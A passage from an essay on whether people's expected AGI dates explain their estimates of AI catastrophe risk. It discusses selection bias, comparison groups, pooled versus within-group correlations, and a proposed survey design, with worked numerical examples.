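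*Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* does the same kind of exercise with real data. Early in the pandemic, one report found that smokers seemed less likely to catch COVID-19. The paper works out what patterns of selection could have produced this result if smoking had no effect on infection, and finds that selection alone can create large associations. According to the paper, such calculations depend on getting the size and direction of the selection right. Nobody has measured how much a person's expected AGI date and risk estimate affect their chance of becoming a well-known voice on AI, so selection could be hiding a strong link, but we don't know whether it is.

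The university example also shows how a lack of long-timeline sceptics could have weakened the correlation among the safety leaders. If some people go into AI safety because AGI seems close and others because the risk seems very high, those who expect AGI later would join only if they thought the risk was unusually high.

### Exceptions to which group?

Whether a person is an exception also depends on whom we compare them with. A risk estimate of 25% was the median among the safety leaders in 2026, but five times the 5% median that Grace and colleagues found among AI researchers in 2023. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the top quarter of researchers' estimates in the December 2024 survey began at 25%.

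Some groups are more worried still. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, using a question adapted from the researchers' survey. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range. The paper attributes the high median partly to who chose to attend, and also to changes in the question and more than two years of progress in AI.

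| | Median risk estimate | How 25% compares |
|---|---|---|
| **Superforecasters (2022)** | 0.38% | 66 times the median |
| **AI experts in the same tournament (2022)** | 3% | 8 times |
| **AI researchers (2023)** | 5% | 5 times |
| **AI researchers (December 2024)** | 10% | 2.5 times |
| **AI safety leaders (2026)** | 25% | Equal |
| **Audience at the Harvard event** | 40–60% | About half |

These figures come from different questions. The tournament's question, for example, was about extinction by 2100, while most of the others included permanent disempowerment. But the groups' estimates would still be far apart even after large corrections for wording.

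A lab leader who expects AGI in 2030 and puts the risk at 20% would be an exception among the safety leaders, whose median date was 2033, because the date is early but the risk estimate is below average. The same person would fit the pattern among the researchers of 2023, whose combined forecast was 2047 and whose median risk estimate was a quarter as high. Amodei's range of 10–25% puts him in roughly this position. Whether the early MIRI writers fit the pattern also depends on the comparison group, since they expected AI late by today's standards but probably earlier than many of their contemporaries did.

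Even within one group, whether a researcher counts as more worried than their peers can depend on whether the benchmark is the mean or the median. Portfolio reports that in December 2024 the mean answer to the general extinction question was 18.3% and the median was 10%. A researcher who expects AGI early and puts the risk at 15% is therefore above the median but below the mean.

Putting everyone into a single large sample doesn't reliably avoid the problem, because it can produce a link that isn't present in any of the groups. Suppose that 80 of 100 safety researchers have early dates and 80 give high risk estimates, with no relation between the two. Among 100 other researchers, 20 have early dates and 20 give high estimates, again with no relation. Then 64 people in the first group and 4 in the second combine an early date with a high estimate. In the combined sample, 68 of the 100 people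 with early dates give high estimates, compared with 32 of the 100 with late dates. Dates therefore seem to matter a lot, but within each group, knowing someone's date would tell you nothing about their risk estimate.

In the combined sample, people who expect AGI sooner do see more risk. But this link may come from what safety researchers read and whom they talk to, without expected dates affecting perceived risk at all. People may also have joined the safety group because of the dates they expected, in which case looking only within groups would hide part of the real effect. The right comparison therefore depends on why people joined their groups.

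### Differences between people and changes within one person

Everything so far compares different people's views. Moving the expected date of AGI by twenty years tests how one person's risk estimate would change, which can give the opposite answer. Here are four invented people, each of whom would lower their risk estimate by ten points if they expected AGI twenty years later.

| | Expects AGI | Risk estimate | Estimate if they had expected the other date |
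|---|---|---|---|
| **Carla** | 2030 | 60% | 50% |
| **Dev** | 2030 | 20% | 10% |
| **Emma** | 2050 | 60% | 70% |
| **Farid** | 2050 | 20% | 30% |

The average risk estimate is 40% for both dates, so dates explain none of the disagreement. But the date affects all four people's estimates and accounts for half of Dev's. Dev and Emma are exceptions of the two familiar kinds, and inferring from them that dates don't influence people's estimates would be wrong for everyone in the table.

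Something similar could be true of the safety leaders, whose dates had a standard deviation of only about four years. If they all accepted McAleese's rate of one percentage point a year, differences in dates would give their risk estimates a standard deviation of about four points, compared with the actual 24. Dates would then account for (4/24)², or about 3%, of the variation, even though a twenty-year delay would lower the typical estimate by twenty points.

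Expected dates and risk estimates can also be closely linked without one causing the other. Some people may think that intelligence is mainly a matter of computing power, and conclude both that AGI is near and that nobody could contain it. Others may think that intelligence needs a body and decades of experience, and conclude that AGI is far off and would be easy to manage. If a chip shortage persuaded someone in the first group that AGI would come ten years later, their risk estimate might not change at all, because they based it on their view of intelligence, not on the date.

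Compared with other people who work on safety, Amodei seems to be a counterexample to the link. But he asks for an extra year or two because he thinks the extra time would greatly reduce the risk, so his own estimate must depend on how much time there is.

Changes in one person's views over time can't alone show whether the expected date affects how much risk they see, either. Yudkowsky grew more worried in the 2000s while his expected date for AI moved later, but he might have become even more worried if he had still expected AI by 2010.

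### What a genuine exception does prove

One good example is enough to prove some claims, however it was found. If even one person expects AGI soon and sincerely sees little danger, expecting it soon isn't enough to make someone pessimistic. A high risk estimate doesn't require an early date if even one person expected AGI late and was very worried. Exceptions also show that other beliefs can outweigh the date, as Andreessen's belief that AI can't have goals does for him.

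Comparing two people shows this more clearly than citing one. Kurzweil might have been even more hopeful if he had expected AGI later, so his example alone doesn't rule out a link. Joy accepted the same dates but didn't share Kurzweil's hope, which shows that something other than the date divided them.

But even if other beliefs can outweigh an early date, early dates may still tend to raise risk estimates. If they raised most people's estimates by ten points, Andreessen's might still be very low, because his belief about goals would leave almost no risk for an early date to increase.

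A counterexample also has to be genuine, and the famous ones are all open to doubt. The lab leaders may be biased, Andreessen uses a weak definition of AGI, and most of the early MIRI writers gave no probability. A large survey can still show a correlation despite some mistakes of this kind, but a single one can undermine an argument based on one person.

### The data that would test the rest

Researchers would need people's reasons as well as their dates and risk estimates to find out how strong the general link is. The Forecasting Research Institute's project with sceptics and concerned experts offers a partial model. The institute's *adversarial-collab* repository contains a file that lists, under aliases, each participant's forecasts of the risk if a given crux turned out one way or the other. Researchers could replace the cruxes with arrival years and ask for the risk of catastrophe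 if AGI arrives in 2030, 2040, 2060 or 2080. They should specify that any delay has ordinary causes, so that people don't imagine an accident and a ban, as Kokotajlo did.

With these answers, anyone could calculate how two people's disagreement would change if they swapped dates. Suppose Gita gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2040 and a 20% chance of arriving between 2040 and 2100. She puts the conditional risk at 30% in the earlier period and 20% in the later one. Hugo gives the two periods 20% and 80%, and puts the conditional risk at 6% and 4%. The formula for total risk by 2100 gives four results.

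| | With Gita's dates | With Hugo's dates |
|---|---|---|
| **Gita's conditional risks** | 28% | 22% |
| **Hugo's conditional risks** | 5.6% | 4.4% |

Gita's estimate is 28% and Hugo's is 4.4%, a gap of 23.6 percentage points. If Hugo adopts Gita's dates, the gap shrinks by only 1.2 points, or about 5%. If Gita adopts Hugo's, it shrinks by 6 points, or about 25%. The share of their disagreement that comes from dates has no single right value, because changing the date changes the estimate more for someone who thinks AGI is dangerous. Reporting both figures for many pairs of people would still be far more informative than reporting one correlation.

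People asked about several possible AGI dates in a row may adjust their later answers to look consistent. To check for this, researchers could ask a random half of the participants about AGI in 2030 and the rest about AGI in 2050, then compare the two groups' average answers.

Researchers would also need to ask about premises, such as whether AI will have goals of its own and how fast it will improve after reaching human level. If dates and risk were still linked among people who agreed about these, it would be harder to argue that the date was only standing in for another belief. It would be better to ask "How many years of work will alignment take?" than "Will researchers solve alignment in time?" The answer to the second question depends partly on when AGI arrives, so comparing only people who give the same answer would remove part of the effect that the researchers wanted to measure.

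The sample would have to include people from AI companies, universities, safety organisations and forecasting groups, whether or not they are well known, and record which group each belongs to. If the true correlation were 0.25, a random sample of about 120 people would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If researchers only counted exceptions, they would need about 300, because a count treats someone close to the median the same as someone at the extreme.

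If researchers asked the same people again every year or so, the conditional risks would show why an estimate had changed. If Gita's total rose from 28% to 29% because she now gave AGI a 90% chance of arriving before 2040, her conditional risks would stay the same. If it rose because an incident like the Hugging Face attack had frightened her, her conditional risks would be higher for every arrival year.
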